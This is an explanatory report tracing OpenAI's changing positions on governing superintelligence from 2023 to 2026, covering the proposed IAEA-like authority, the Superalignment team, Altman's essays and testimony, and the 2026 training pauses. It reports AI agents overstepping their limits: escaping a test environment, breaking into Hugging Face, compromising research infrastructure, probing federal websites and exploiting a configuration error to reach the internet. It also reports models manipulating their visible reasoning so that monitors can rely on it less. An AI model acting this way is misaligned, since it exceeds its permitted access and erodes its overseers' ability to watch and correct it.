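# OpenAI's changing position on superintelligence since 2023

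## The 2023 proposal for an international authority above a capability threshold

OpenAI, the American artificial intelligence company that makes ChatGPT, started in 2015 with the aim of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which its Charter, a statement of principles, defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's mission under the Charter is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Superintelligence would be more capable than AGI. The word rarely appeared on OpenAI's official blog before 2023, and since then the company's leaders have taken several positions on who, if anyone, should have the power to restrain superintelligent systems.

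OpenAI set out the first of those positions on 22 May 2023 in a short blog post, *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). Three of the company's co-founders wrote it: Sam Altman, its chief executive, Greg Brockman, its president, and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist. The post defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". It calls it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. It is unclear whether this forecast describes AGI or superintelligence. A newsletter commentary published the same week, The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023), considered the ambiguity deliberate. *Governance of superintelligence* counts existential risk among the dangers and concludes that society cannot simply wait for harm and then react.

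The 2023 proposal used the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as its model for the authority. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, and it was founded in 1957. It promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects power plants and research reactors to check that states without nuclear weapons are not diverting material to military programmes.

### The three parts of the post

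Altman, Brockman and Sutskever began by calling for coordination among the leading developers and suggested two ways to achieve it. Major governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would enter, or the developers could make an agreement, backed by a new international organisation, to limit the annual growth of frontier AI capability. Both ideas addressed a concern OpenAI had already stated in its Charter, that a late-stage race to AGI might leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI had also promised there to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

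"Governance of superintelligence" gave no figure for the cap and no unit for measuring growth. The Algorithmic Bridge also found the idea hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rejection of the six-month pause that Elon Musk and others had called for in March. In April Brockman had defended gradual releases with what AI researchers call the overhang argument: if development stops while chips, algorithms and data keep improving, capability will jump when it resumes. The argument also applies to a cap, but less strongly, because a cap would still allow some growth in capability every year.

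"Governance of superintelligence" says that the world will likely eventually need "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". This agency would have the power to inspect AI systems, order audits, test whether systems met safety standards, restrict how widely developers deployed them and set the level of security around them. Before it exists, companies could voluntarily adopt some of the rules it might one day impose, and individual countries could then put those rules into effect. The post says the agency should focus on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country.

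The third part of the proposal is that somebody has to work out how to make a superintelligence safe, which nobody knew how to do in May 2023. "Governance of superintelligence" also says that decisions about the most powerful systems need strong public oversight, and that people around the world should set the limits democratically. It says that OpenAI did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

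### What the threshold does

The authority would oversee only efforts above the threshold. It could inspect them, require audits and safety tests, and limit deployment. "Governance of superintelligence" does not propose prohibiting superintelligence, and its list of the authority's powers, which ends in "etc.", includes no explicit power to halt the training of a model. Under the proposal as written, a company could build a superintelligence under inspection, and the authority could then limit its release.

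"Governance of superintelligence" proposed that companies and open-source projects be allowed to develop models below the threshold without this kind of regulation, including "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". It argued that the systems of 2023 carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying strict standards to them would weaken the focus on systems above the threshold. Altman wrote on Twitter that day, in a message that CriptoTendencias reproduced, that regulation should not constrain AI "below a high capability threshold".

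The post does not give a number for the threshold. It describes a threshold of capability "or resources like compute", meaning the computing power that goes into a model, and says that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way" towards making the idea workable. An outsider can estimate compute from chips and electricity, but measuring capability requires testing the system. Six days earlier, in *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman had told the U.S. Senate that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but a capability threshold would be more accurate.

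The exemption drew immediate criticism. Jabberwocking's *Should AI be regulated?*, a blog post published the next day, objected that superintelligence was nearly twenty years away, so a rule that applied only at that level would leave ChatGPT and everything else OpenAI sold unregulated. In *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2023) treated audits and licences as the ordinary way to show that a product is safe and its makers competent. She also suspected that heavy regulation of only the most capable systems would benefit a company already in the lead by holding back any competitor that came close.

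The two complaints cannot easily both hold in full, since a threshold too high to bind OpenAI is also too high to burden its rivals. Jabberwocking's is better supported by the text. The proposal reserved the authority for systems with "power beyond any technology yet created", which no product of 2023 had. OpenAI could answer that it also called for work on the risks of existing AI, and that the exemption covers only the proposed regime, not other law. But the proposal did list audits among the burdens to avoid, and to that extent Bryson's objection stands.

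### Why build it, and why not stop

"Governance of superintelligence" acknowledged that the technology might threaten human survival, but gave two reasons to build it. The first was that superintelligence was expected to lead to a much better world, with astonishing economic growth and help on problems that people cannot solve alone. The post saw early signs of this in education, creative work and personal productivity. The second was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because the rewards are enormous, the cost of building it falls each year, the number of builders is rising, and superintelligence lies on the path that the technology is already taking. The post said that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

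This second reason is in tension with the proposal for an authority. An agency responsible for every effort above a threshold has to find those efforts, including undeclared ones, and monitoring the world's chips and electricity to do so is surveillance of a sort. OpenAI might reply that this would be much lighter than the surveillance needed for a permanent ban, because the agency would need to watch only the largest data centres, whereas a ban would have to reach smaller and smaller projects as costs fell. But the post does not address what the authority would do if costs fell so far that a project too small for inspectors to notice could build a superintelligence.

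### Objections to the threshold and to the nuclear model

Several critics objected that the proposal lacked clear definitions. The news site Quartz remarked that it was unclear which models would fall below the capability threshold. The Algorithmic Bridge argued that superintelligence itself had no definition beyond being somewhere above AGI. Ian Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, argued that states act together against a danger only once they agree on what it is and that it is credible, and that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world.

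Nuclear history gives some support for a first proposal that, like the post, sets no number for its threshold. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments negotiated the line between peaceful and dangerous uses of the atom, since the technology itself did not determine it. Most proliferation crises centered on disputes about where that line lay. Governments also took more than a decade after the Second World War to create the first international nuclear authority. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), its first safeguards applied only to research reactors and small power reactors, and expanded from there. But without a number, readers of the post could not tell at what point OpenAI itself would have to submit to the proposed authority.

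Another objection is that AI is harder to inspect than nuclear material. A bomb requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which leave traces that routine inspections can detect. AI is general-purpose software, which Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, judged difficult if not impossible to contain, especially once developers publish their models openly. The post's reference to compute and energy partly answers this objection, because data centres, like reactors, are physical sites that can be inspected. It is less help with the rest of the authority's job. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that inspectors can count centrifuges without being as capable as the thing they inspect, but that they would need to be as capable as an AI system to verify its capability. An agency with ordinary staff could meter the chips in a data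 centre, but to test a superintelligence against safety standards, it would first need much of the knowledge that the third part of the post describes as missing.

Quartz also cited North Korea as a blow to the IAEA's record. According to the agency's own *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002), inspectors caught the problem early. North Korea submitted its first declaration in May 1992, inspections began, and the agency's analysis soon suggested that the country had undeclared plutonium. The government refused access to two sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste. In April 1993 the agency's board found North Korea in breach of its obligations and referred the case to the UN Security Council. North Korea left the agency in June 1994 and ordered the remaining inspectors out in December 2002. It announced in January 2003 that the Non-Proliferation Treaty no longer bound it, and it tested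 nuclear weapons in 2006 and 2009 (International Peace Institute, 2010). Inspectors returned after the 2003 announcement but left again in April 2009 (IAEA, 2009).

In North Korea's case, enforcement failed even though detection had worked. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, attributes this to the agency's design. The IAEA inspects, weighs evidence and makes recommendations, but any punishment depends on the Security Council and individual states. Defenders of the model can fairly say that North Korea is an exception. Afina and Lewis, who reject the analogy for AI, still call the agency's safeguards "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and credit it with helping to reverse other violations. Detection has also had gaps. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) counts the discovery of Iran's secret enrichment plants as a success for the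 agency's monitoring, but according to Wasil, Iranian whistleblowers exposed the programme and the inspectors confirmed it afterwards.

OpenAI had asked only for "something like" the IAEA, and its proposed authority would have had powers the agency lacks, such as restricting deployment directly. OpenAI did not explain how the authority would make an unwilling government comply. In a June 2023 commentary for the Hudson Institute, Mike Watson quipped that if the alarm was justified and the remedy was an IAEA, "then we're already doomed". His criticism has some force, because OpenAI itself said the technology might endanger everyone, and a single government that refused to comply could be enough to create that danger.

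### The Superalignment team

An international authority needed governments, but OpenAI could start the technical work in the third part alone, and it did so within seven weeks. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), dated 5 July, announced a team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led its work on alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI gave the team four years to solve the core technical problems and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI now said that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

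OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that the usual method of aligning a model relied on people to judge its behaviour, and that people would not be able to judge systems much smarter than themselves. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then use vast amounts of compute to run it on the problem of aligning superintelligence. To make sure it could trust such a system, OpenAI would use AI to help evaluate tasks too difficult for people, search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, and deliberately train some models to be misaligned to see whether its tests detected them.

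The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the group and moved its remaining staff, about 25 people, to other work. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled for compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more compute. One said OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%, and so could have delayed providing most of it until the fourth year. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

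According to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024), the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into its research teams. Altman and Brockman replied to Leike in a joint post and promised to keep raising the standard of safety work with each new model. They emphasized rigorous testing of the models then in development much more than theoretical methods for controlling the far more powerful systems that the team had been created to study.

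## The 2025 essays that made superintelligence OpenAI's goal

Altman published two essays on his personal blog in 2025. In the first, less than eight months after the Superalignment team broke up, he wrote that OpenAI was beginning to aim at superintelligence. The essays carry less formal weight than the 2023 proposal, which OpenAI published on its own site under the names of three co-founders. But Altman runs the company, and in both essays he uses "we" to describe what OpenAI believes and intends.

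### "Reflections"

Altman posted the first essay on 5 January 2025, according to VentureBeat (2025), to mark the second anniversary of ChatGPT. Much of Altman's *Reflections* (2025) is memoir, including an account of the weekend in November 2023 when OpenAI's board fired him. He called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, himself included. Near the end, he wrote that OpenAI was now "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", and that in 2025 the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce". He said the company was beginning to turn its aim beyond AGI, "to superintelligence in the true sense of the word". He did not define that sense, but said superintelligence could speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people can manage alone, and so increase prosperity.

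His case for safety rested on releasing AI "iteratively and gradually", so that society has time to adapt and OpenAI can learn from experience. He had explained the reasoning more fully at a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in May 2023. According to the official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told Senator Chris Coons that building a very powerful system in secret and then "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. He said it was better to release systems while they were still weak, let people find their limits, and use what everyone learned to make the next system safer and decide what rules it needed.

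The argument rests on the assumptions that early mistakes are small enough to recover from and that one system's behaviour is a fair guide to the next one's. Both assumptions are reasonable for a chatbot but much weaker for superintelligence, because OpenAI itself had said in 2023 that people would be unable to judge the behaviour of systems much smarter than themselves. In a Bloomberg interview that TIME quoted that January, Altman said he could believe the risks were real and still think that the only appropriate way to address them was "to ship product and learn". He did not say when a product would become too dangerous to learn from in this way.

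### "The Gentle Singularity"

Altman (2025) wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June, that the takeoff had already started and that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence". A takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capabilities that leads to a singularity, a period in which machines that help to improve themselves drive technological change too fast for people to foresee what comes next.

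Altman described several self-reinforcing loops. Scientists were using AI to speed up AI research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement" because no system was yet rewriting its own code without people. The money AI earned was paying for more data centres. He thought robots would soon be able to build other robots and, in time, run the mines and factories that supply chip plants. He expected AI systems capable of novel insights in 2026 and thought robots able to do real-world tasks might arrive in 2027.

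Altman argued that the singularity would be gentle because people would live through it a little at a time. Exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, he wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". People in 2020 would have found the AI of 2025 hard to believe, but by 2025 most of its users were accustomed to it.

Altman proposed two steps. The first was to solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems would reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term. His example of misalignment was the social media feed, which exploits short-term preferences to keep people scrolling. The second was to make superintelligence cheap and widely available, without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. Users would have a lot of freedom within "broad bounds society has to decide on". Altman wrote that OpenAI did many things by then, but "before anything else,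 we are a superintelligence research company".

The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, thought this was hardly a plan. In his summary, OpenAI would solve alignment, distribute the result widely, and trust society to cope somehow. Altman gave no hint of how anyone would solve alignment, or that it might be hard. Mowshowitz also found the two steps contradictory, since an AI that acts on what everyone collectively wants cannot also do whatever its user wants. He accused Altman of leaving the difficult questions to "society" while avoiding the conversation that Altman himself said the world should start.

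Altman's essay contains a partial answer to the charge of contradiction. If society sets limits and each user chooses freely within them, collective wishes and individual freedom apply to different decisions. OpenAI had proposed the same arrangement in 2023. Altman also put alignment before distribution, so he was not proposing to distribute a superintelligence that nobody could control. On muddling through, he conceded that some things would "go really wrong" and relied on society's capacity to learn and adapt.

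That last reply is the weakest. Mowshowitz pointed out that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or to a competitor that outdoes them at everything, and Altman's essay addresses neither case. Altman also did not say what OpenAI would do if superintelligence came within reach before anyone had completed the first step.

### What the essays left out

Neither essay mentions an international authority, audits or a capability threshold. In "Reflections", the only governance Altman discussed was that of OpenAI's own board. "The Gentle Singularity" mentions "good governance" once, in parentheses, as one of the things that would let people have almost anything they wanted. Altman's second step called for spreading superintelligence widely, but he named no institution that would stop a company or a country from keeping it to itself. The authority proposed in 2023 would have had the power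 to restrict deployment. It could in principle have approved wide distribution of systems that passed its tests, so the two ideas are compatible, but Altman did not connect them.

OpenAI's aim changed less than the word "superintelligence" in its self-description suggests. In 2023, it had already published a post about superintelligence that explained "why we are building this technology at all". But that post was about how the world should govern such systems, while the 2025 essays are about reaching them and enjoying the results. TIME observed that OpenAI had previously emphasised that its mission was AGI, not superintelligence, and that "Reflections" suggested a shift.

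The 2023 and 2025 texts are most alike on the public's role. In 2023 OpenAI planned to experiment with ways for the public to set limits on AI democratically. In January 2025 Altman was asked on X whether the public should have a say in whether it wants superintelligence at all. He said yes and hoped for much more public debate "very soon". In June he still hoped the world would start a conversation. The 2025 essays omit a stronger demand from 2023, that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems be subject to public oversight.

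### Drawing a line on a smooth curve

If progress is one smooth curve, it might seem that there is no obvious place to put a threshold for superintelligence. Suppose that capability could be measured by a single number and grew exponentially, so that C(t) = C₀eᵏᵗ, where C₀ is today's level and k is the rate of growth. Capability would then grow by the same factor, eᵏˢ, over any period of length s, so no bend in the curve would mark where superintelligence begins.

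But the same curve reaches any level L above today's exactly once, at time t = ln(L/C₀)/k. If capability doubled every year, it would reach sixteen times its present level in four years. People have to choose the level on a smooth curve, and they can still do so even though they can always argue for one slightly higher or lower, as with speed limits. A regulator should prefer a smooth curve to a sudden jump, which could carry a system far past the chosen level without warning.

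A model can be superb at one task and poor at another, so a capability threshold has to name particular abilities. When Senator Jon Ossoff pressed him in 2023, Altman suggested the ability to manipulate what people believe or do and the ability to help create novel biological agents. Computing power is a rougher measure. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), his written evidence to the Senate that May, Altman wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, so a limit on resources corresponds to a level of capability. That correspondence changes as methods improve, and Altman had told Ossoff that a compute threshold would have to move down when researchers found more efficient algorithms.

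The speed of progress is a more serious difficulty. Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that AI might let researchers do a decade's work in a year, or even in a month. OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before release. If research moved ten times faster than it does now, a test of that length would span about five years of progress at the present pace. Even an inspector who knew exactly where the line was could finish too late for the inspection to be useful.

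### The Senate testimonies of 2023 and 2025

Altman's position on government approval changed more clearly than his writing did. At the May 2023 hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms. Altman first proposed a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Second, he wanted safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto other computers. Third, he proposed audits by independent experts. His opening statement had suggested licensing and testing for both "development and release". When Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that any licensing scheme could cover so much, he explained that he meant it for the approach to AGI, not for the models available then.

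Two years later, on 8 May 2025, Altman returned to the Senate for a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Fortune (2025) described the lawmakers as largely friendly and the hearing as focused on beating China. In his written testimony, Altman asked for more chips, energy and data centres, said OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Trump's term, and did not mention a licensing agency or superintelligence. In the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025), Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be for America to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous". He argued that the best models need computing power, algorithms and data, and that if rules held American companies back on any of these, people would turn to products made elsewhere. The other three witnesses said the National Institute of Standards and Technology,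 a federal agency, should set standards for AI. Altman thought this could be helpful but was not needed, and he was nervous about setting standards too early.

The two testimonies can be reconciled. Cruz asked about a heavy-handed process for AI in general, while in 2023 Altman had wanted to license only systems above a high threshold. In 2025 Altman also told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk, and called external testing a critical part of OpenAI's process.

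But requiring a model to pass certain tests before its developer can get a licence is a form of prior approval, and Altman did not tell Cruz that he still favoured this for the most powerful systems. Schatz gave him another chance to say so, noting that nobody on the committee was proposing European-style approval and asking whether self-regulation was enough for now. Altman said no, "some policy is good", but added that "as I've learned more about how the world works, I'm more afraid" of policy that goes too far.

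In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". That may explain Altman's tone, but he kept the position. In mid-2026, The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* cited people familiar with his message, who said he was urging Congress to reject mandatory federal sign-off before release and pay for more government testing instead.

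### The post of November 2025

OpenAI itself returned to the subject on 6 November 2025 with *AI progress and recommendations*, which brought back something like the two tiers of 2023. OpenAI argued that AI at around its 2025 level should spread everywhere, with minimal new regulation for most developers and almost all uses, and without separate rules in each of the fifty states. If superintelligence developed and spread at a speed humanity had never seen, OpenAI doubted that ordinary regulation could do much and expected to work closely with the governments of several countries, particularly on bioterrorism and self-improving AI.

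The 2023 proposal sorted projects into tiers by capability or computing power. The November tiers instead follow two schools of thought about how AI will develop, one in which society adapts as it did to the printing press and one in which it cannot. OpenAI did not say what evidence would show which was right, or who would decide. It wanted "accountability to public institutions", but it described coordination with governments and did not propose giving any agency the power to inspect or refuse.

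OpenAI also raised two kinds of restraint that Altman's essays had not. It said that safety research could inform global decisions, such as "whether the whole field should slow development" as systems capable of recursive self-improvement came closer. It also said that, obviously, "no one should deploy superintelligent systems" without being able to align and control them robustly, and that developing this ability required more technical work.

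Whether the second of these also forbids building such a system depends on how broadly "deploy" is read. A broad reading is defensible, because a company that sets a superintelligence to work on its own research is using it, even if no customer ever sees it, and a system that nobody can control may be dangerous in the laboratory. Altman had allowed for that danger in 2023, when he told Senator Josh Hawley that OpenAI saw no reason to fear creating something dangerous while training its next model, "but that may happen".

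The wording favours the narrower reading. In the sentence just before, OpenAI wrote of slowing "development" and treated that as a decision for the world to make later, whereas the condition on deployment is firm and immediate. OpenAI also needs to build advanced systems to study how to align them. As written, the condition would let a company train a superintelligence it did not yet know how to control, as long as it did not deploy it. OpenAI has since applied some precautions before deployment. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), OpenAI's "critical" level of cyber capability calls for stronger safeguards during development as well as before release, though these do not settle whether a company should develop such a model at all.

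### Reversal or change of emphasis

The argument that OpenAI reversed itself is strongest on timing. In 2023 it wanted an authority to oversee superintelligence, which it said might be ten years away. By June 2025 Altman thought the takeoff had begun. If the approach of superintelligence was the reason for an authority, that reason had become more pressing, yet he no longer mentioned one. In the same period he stopped asking Congress to require licences and began to warn against prior approval. OpenAI had also closed the team it created to solve alignment, although Altman now made solving alignment the first step of his plan.

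Those who see continuity can argue that OpenAI had never proposed to stop working toward superintelligence. In 2023 it said that preventing superintelligence would be risky and difficult, and concluded, "So we have to get it right." The Algorithmic Bridge noted at the time that within three months Altman had gone from treating superintelligence as a long-term matter to saying that planning for it should begin. The idea of a smooth curve also dates back to at least 2023, when OpenAI wrote that the first AGI would be "just a point along a continuum of intelligence". Altman had also raised the worry about China in his first testimony, where he named losing ground to it as one of the dangers of a new agency.

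In Faster, Please's *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (2025), the economics writer James Pethokoukis, who is sympathetic to the idea of a gentle singularity, read the June essay as an attempt to calm a public worried about jobs by making superintelligence seem inevitable but incremental. An essay with that purpose has little reason to mention inspectors, and leaving them out does not mean OpenAI had withdrawn the proposal. In 2026, OpenAI said it had "long believed" in an international body.

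The stronger argument is that OpenAI's aim did not change, since it was already trying to build superintelligence when it called for an international authority to oversee it. Altman did reverse his position on approval before release, and he came close to saying so in his answer to Schatz. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI changed its position on the international authority. It did not renounce the idea in any of the three 2025 texts, but in November, when it discussed what governments should do about superintelligence, it asked them only to coordinate.

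## The renewed call for an international body and slower development

In April 2026 OpenAI again presented superintelligence as a problem for governments, but mainly an economic one. Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) starts from the premise that the world is moving toward superintelligence and that "incremental policy updates won't be enough". It offers early, exploratory ideas for expanding opportunity, sharing prosperity and building resilient institutions. OpenAI did not mention an international authority or a capability threshold when it announced the paper. It asked for comments, received more than 400 by June, and offered grants of up to $100,000 for related research, plus up to $1 million in credits for its own models.

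### The plan of June 2026

On 8 June, a plan by Altman and Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, revived the proposal for an international body. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI efforts and reduce catastrophic risk. It should allow the world to act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety work and society's defences could keep up. They thought coordination was necessary because commercial and national competition creates incentives that are hard to escape.

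The organisation proposed in June is closer to the cap on annual growth that OpenAI suggested in 2023 than to the inspecting authority. It would affect the pace of development, but Altman and Pachocki did not mention inspections, audits or a threshold, or say who would decide that development needed to slow.

They also listed three goals for the company. OpenAI first wanted to build an automated AI researcher, which would increasingly do AI research itself under human direction. It also wanted to accelerate the economy and give everyone on Earth a "personal AGI". Altman had announced a timetable for the automated researcher in October 2025. According to Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, he expected an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated researcher by 2028. According to the more cautious June plan,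 AI systems working with OpenAI's staff "may" be doing "a significant fraction" of the company's research by March 2028.

Altman and Pachocki expected AI systems that do AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. OpenAI's first goal was therefore to build such systems, even though the international organisation might one day have to slow their development. They justified this by arguing that alignment is a hard research problem, and that people will need capable AI systems to test ideas and find mistakes to solve it in time.

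### "An Alien Mind"

Pachocki was much blunter three months later in *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026. He argued that AI has become more intelligent mainly because developers have trained it with more computing power. He saw new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, since researchers with more compute tend to make more of them. Automated research would extend this pattern because compute would provide automated researchers as well as bigger models, and those researchers could improve both the next model and the hardware it runs on. Based on internal results, he had "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement.

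He did not include those results in the essay, so outsiders cannot check the most important step, from fast progress led by people to fast progress led by AI. The long trend he described is not enough by itself to establish that step, because automated research could still be limited by something else, such as computing power for experiments.

Pachocki's case against continuing at full speed concerns generalisation, a model's ability to apply what it learned in training to unfamiliar situations. Developers usually reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. This works well on average but depends on how much the training covered. His example was from July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people,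 but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. Developers can also train a model on material that encourages good conduct. But if they then train it hard enough on very difficult objectives, he wrote, it can learn to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit the goal.

Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, developers have to watch what their models do. OpenAI relied mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Pachocki reported that OpenAI could rely on this less and less, including with Astra, its newest class of models. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. They have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can solve more problems without writing any reasoning down. In *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, Mowshowitz called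 Astra's lack of monitorability alarming.

Pachocki concluded that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted those standards to be mandatory for continued development. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them.

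He nevertheless saw defence against other AI as a strong reason to keep training much smarter models quickly. Models were becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thought there was little time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. Later, defenders would need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

The argument for building defensive models quickly depends on what attackers would otherwise have. If dangerous models will exist whatever OpenAI does, defenders without a good model will be at a disadvantage. But if governments could slow every leading developer, attackers would also get their models later, and defenders would have less need to hurry. A defensive model may itself be dangerous. OpenAI had restricted work on Astra in August after finding preliminary evidence that it might have "critical" cyber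 capabilities, the highest level in the company's risk policy. Pachocki accepted part of this objection and wrote that defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness".

### How much of the research AI agents do

OpenAI published figures on its own acceleration the same day in *Research acceleration* (2026). It reported that by mid-August its research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges developers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were running more of them than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though they also had far more computing power.

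The 3.1 figure measures running time, so an agent that spends a day on a failed attempt counts as much as one that spends a day succeeding. Agents also still needed help from people, who intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI warned that research as a whole would probably speed up by less than these measures, because the work hardest to automate becomes the bottleneck. For example, if people still had to do a fifth of the original work at their old speed, research could go at most five times as fast, however many agents OpenAI ran.

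Even so, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern on schedule. It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said, without the hedging of the June plan, that it was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But it wrote that rapid recursive self-improvement was not "necessarily an outcome we should pursue", and that the choice should depend on human control and on informed democratic decisions.

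### Altman on pacing and at the United Nations

Within a week, on 12 September, Altman backed a call to slow down, or "pace the frontier", from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver so that AI companies could coordinate without legal risk. Two days later Altman wrote that OpenAI would welcome federal safety requirements but did not need to wait for them, or for a waiver, before starting. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won’t wait for Congress to slow down AI* that Altman stressed that pacing did not mean stopping. Altman also said that OpenAI now wrote a safety case, an explicit argument that a system is safe enough, before any training run it expected to increase capability significantly.

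This went further than OpenAI's post of November 2025, in which the only firm condition applied to deployment. Altman made the point more strongly on 23 September, when he told the UN Security Council that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Altman said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether estimated at 10% or 0.1%. He asked for common standards for testing capabilities, assessing risks and maintaining human oversight, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid incident reporting and secure channels between governments and technical experts.

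According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI CEO奥尔特曼联合国演讲* (2026), Altman singled out recursive self-improvement as a reason for great caution, because automating AI development could make it much faster. In Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), he cited times when rival countries had worked together "in the face of a powerful new technology". The nuclear comparison of 2023 was based on the same idea.

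The US government, the one that mattered most to OpenAI, disagreed. President Trump had told the UN the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). He and Chinese President Xi Jinping also agreed that week to share information about AI dangers, but Trump said afterwards that America would not be "putting on brakes".

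### What OpenAI paused

Altman told the Council that OpenAI had "unilaterally slowed down in the past." It had done so that summer. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that ran code during training. It then suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said on 18 August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described a pause in "some aspects" of training.

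The second pause became public a few days after the UN address. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites during the summer. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to pause again. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gave a different cause: a research model had exploited a configuration error in September to gain limited internet access. The two explanations are compatible if both problems became pressing at about the same time.

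Reports disagree on how long the pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, which would put the stop around 20 September, before Altman's speech. By Condon's account, OpenAI decided to pause on or just after 25 September, which would make the pause about six days. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* carried OpenAI's 23 October announcement that it had restarted both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. If Radar Digital's date is right, they had already been running again for three weeks. The public learned of the halt and the restart from OpenAI.

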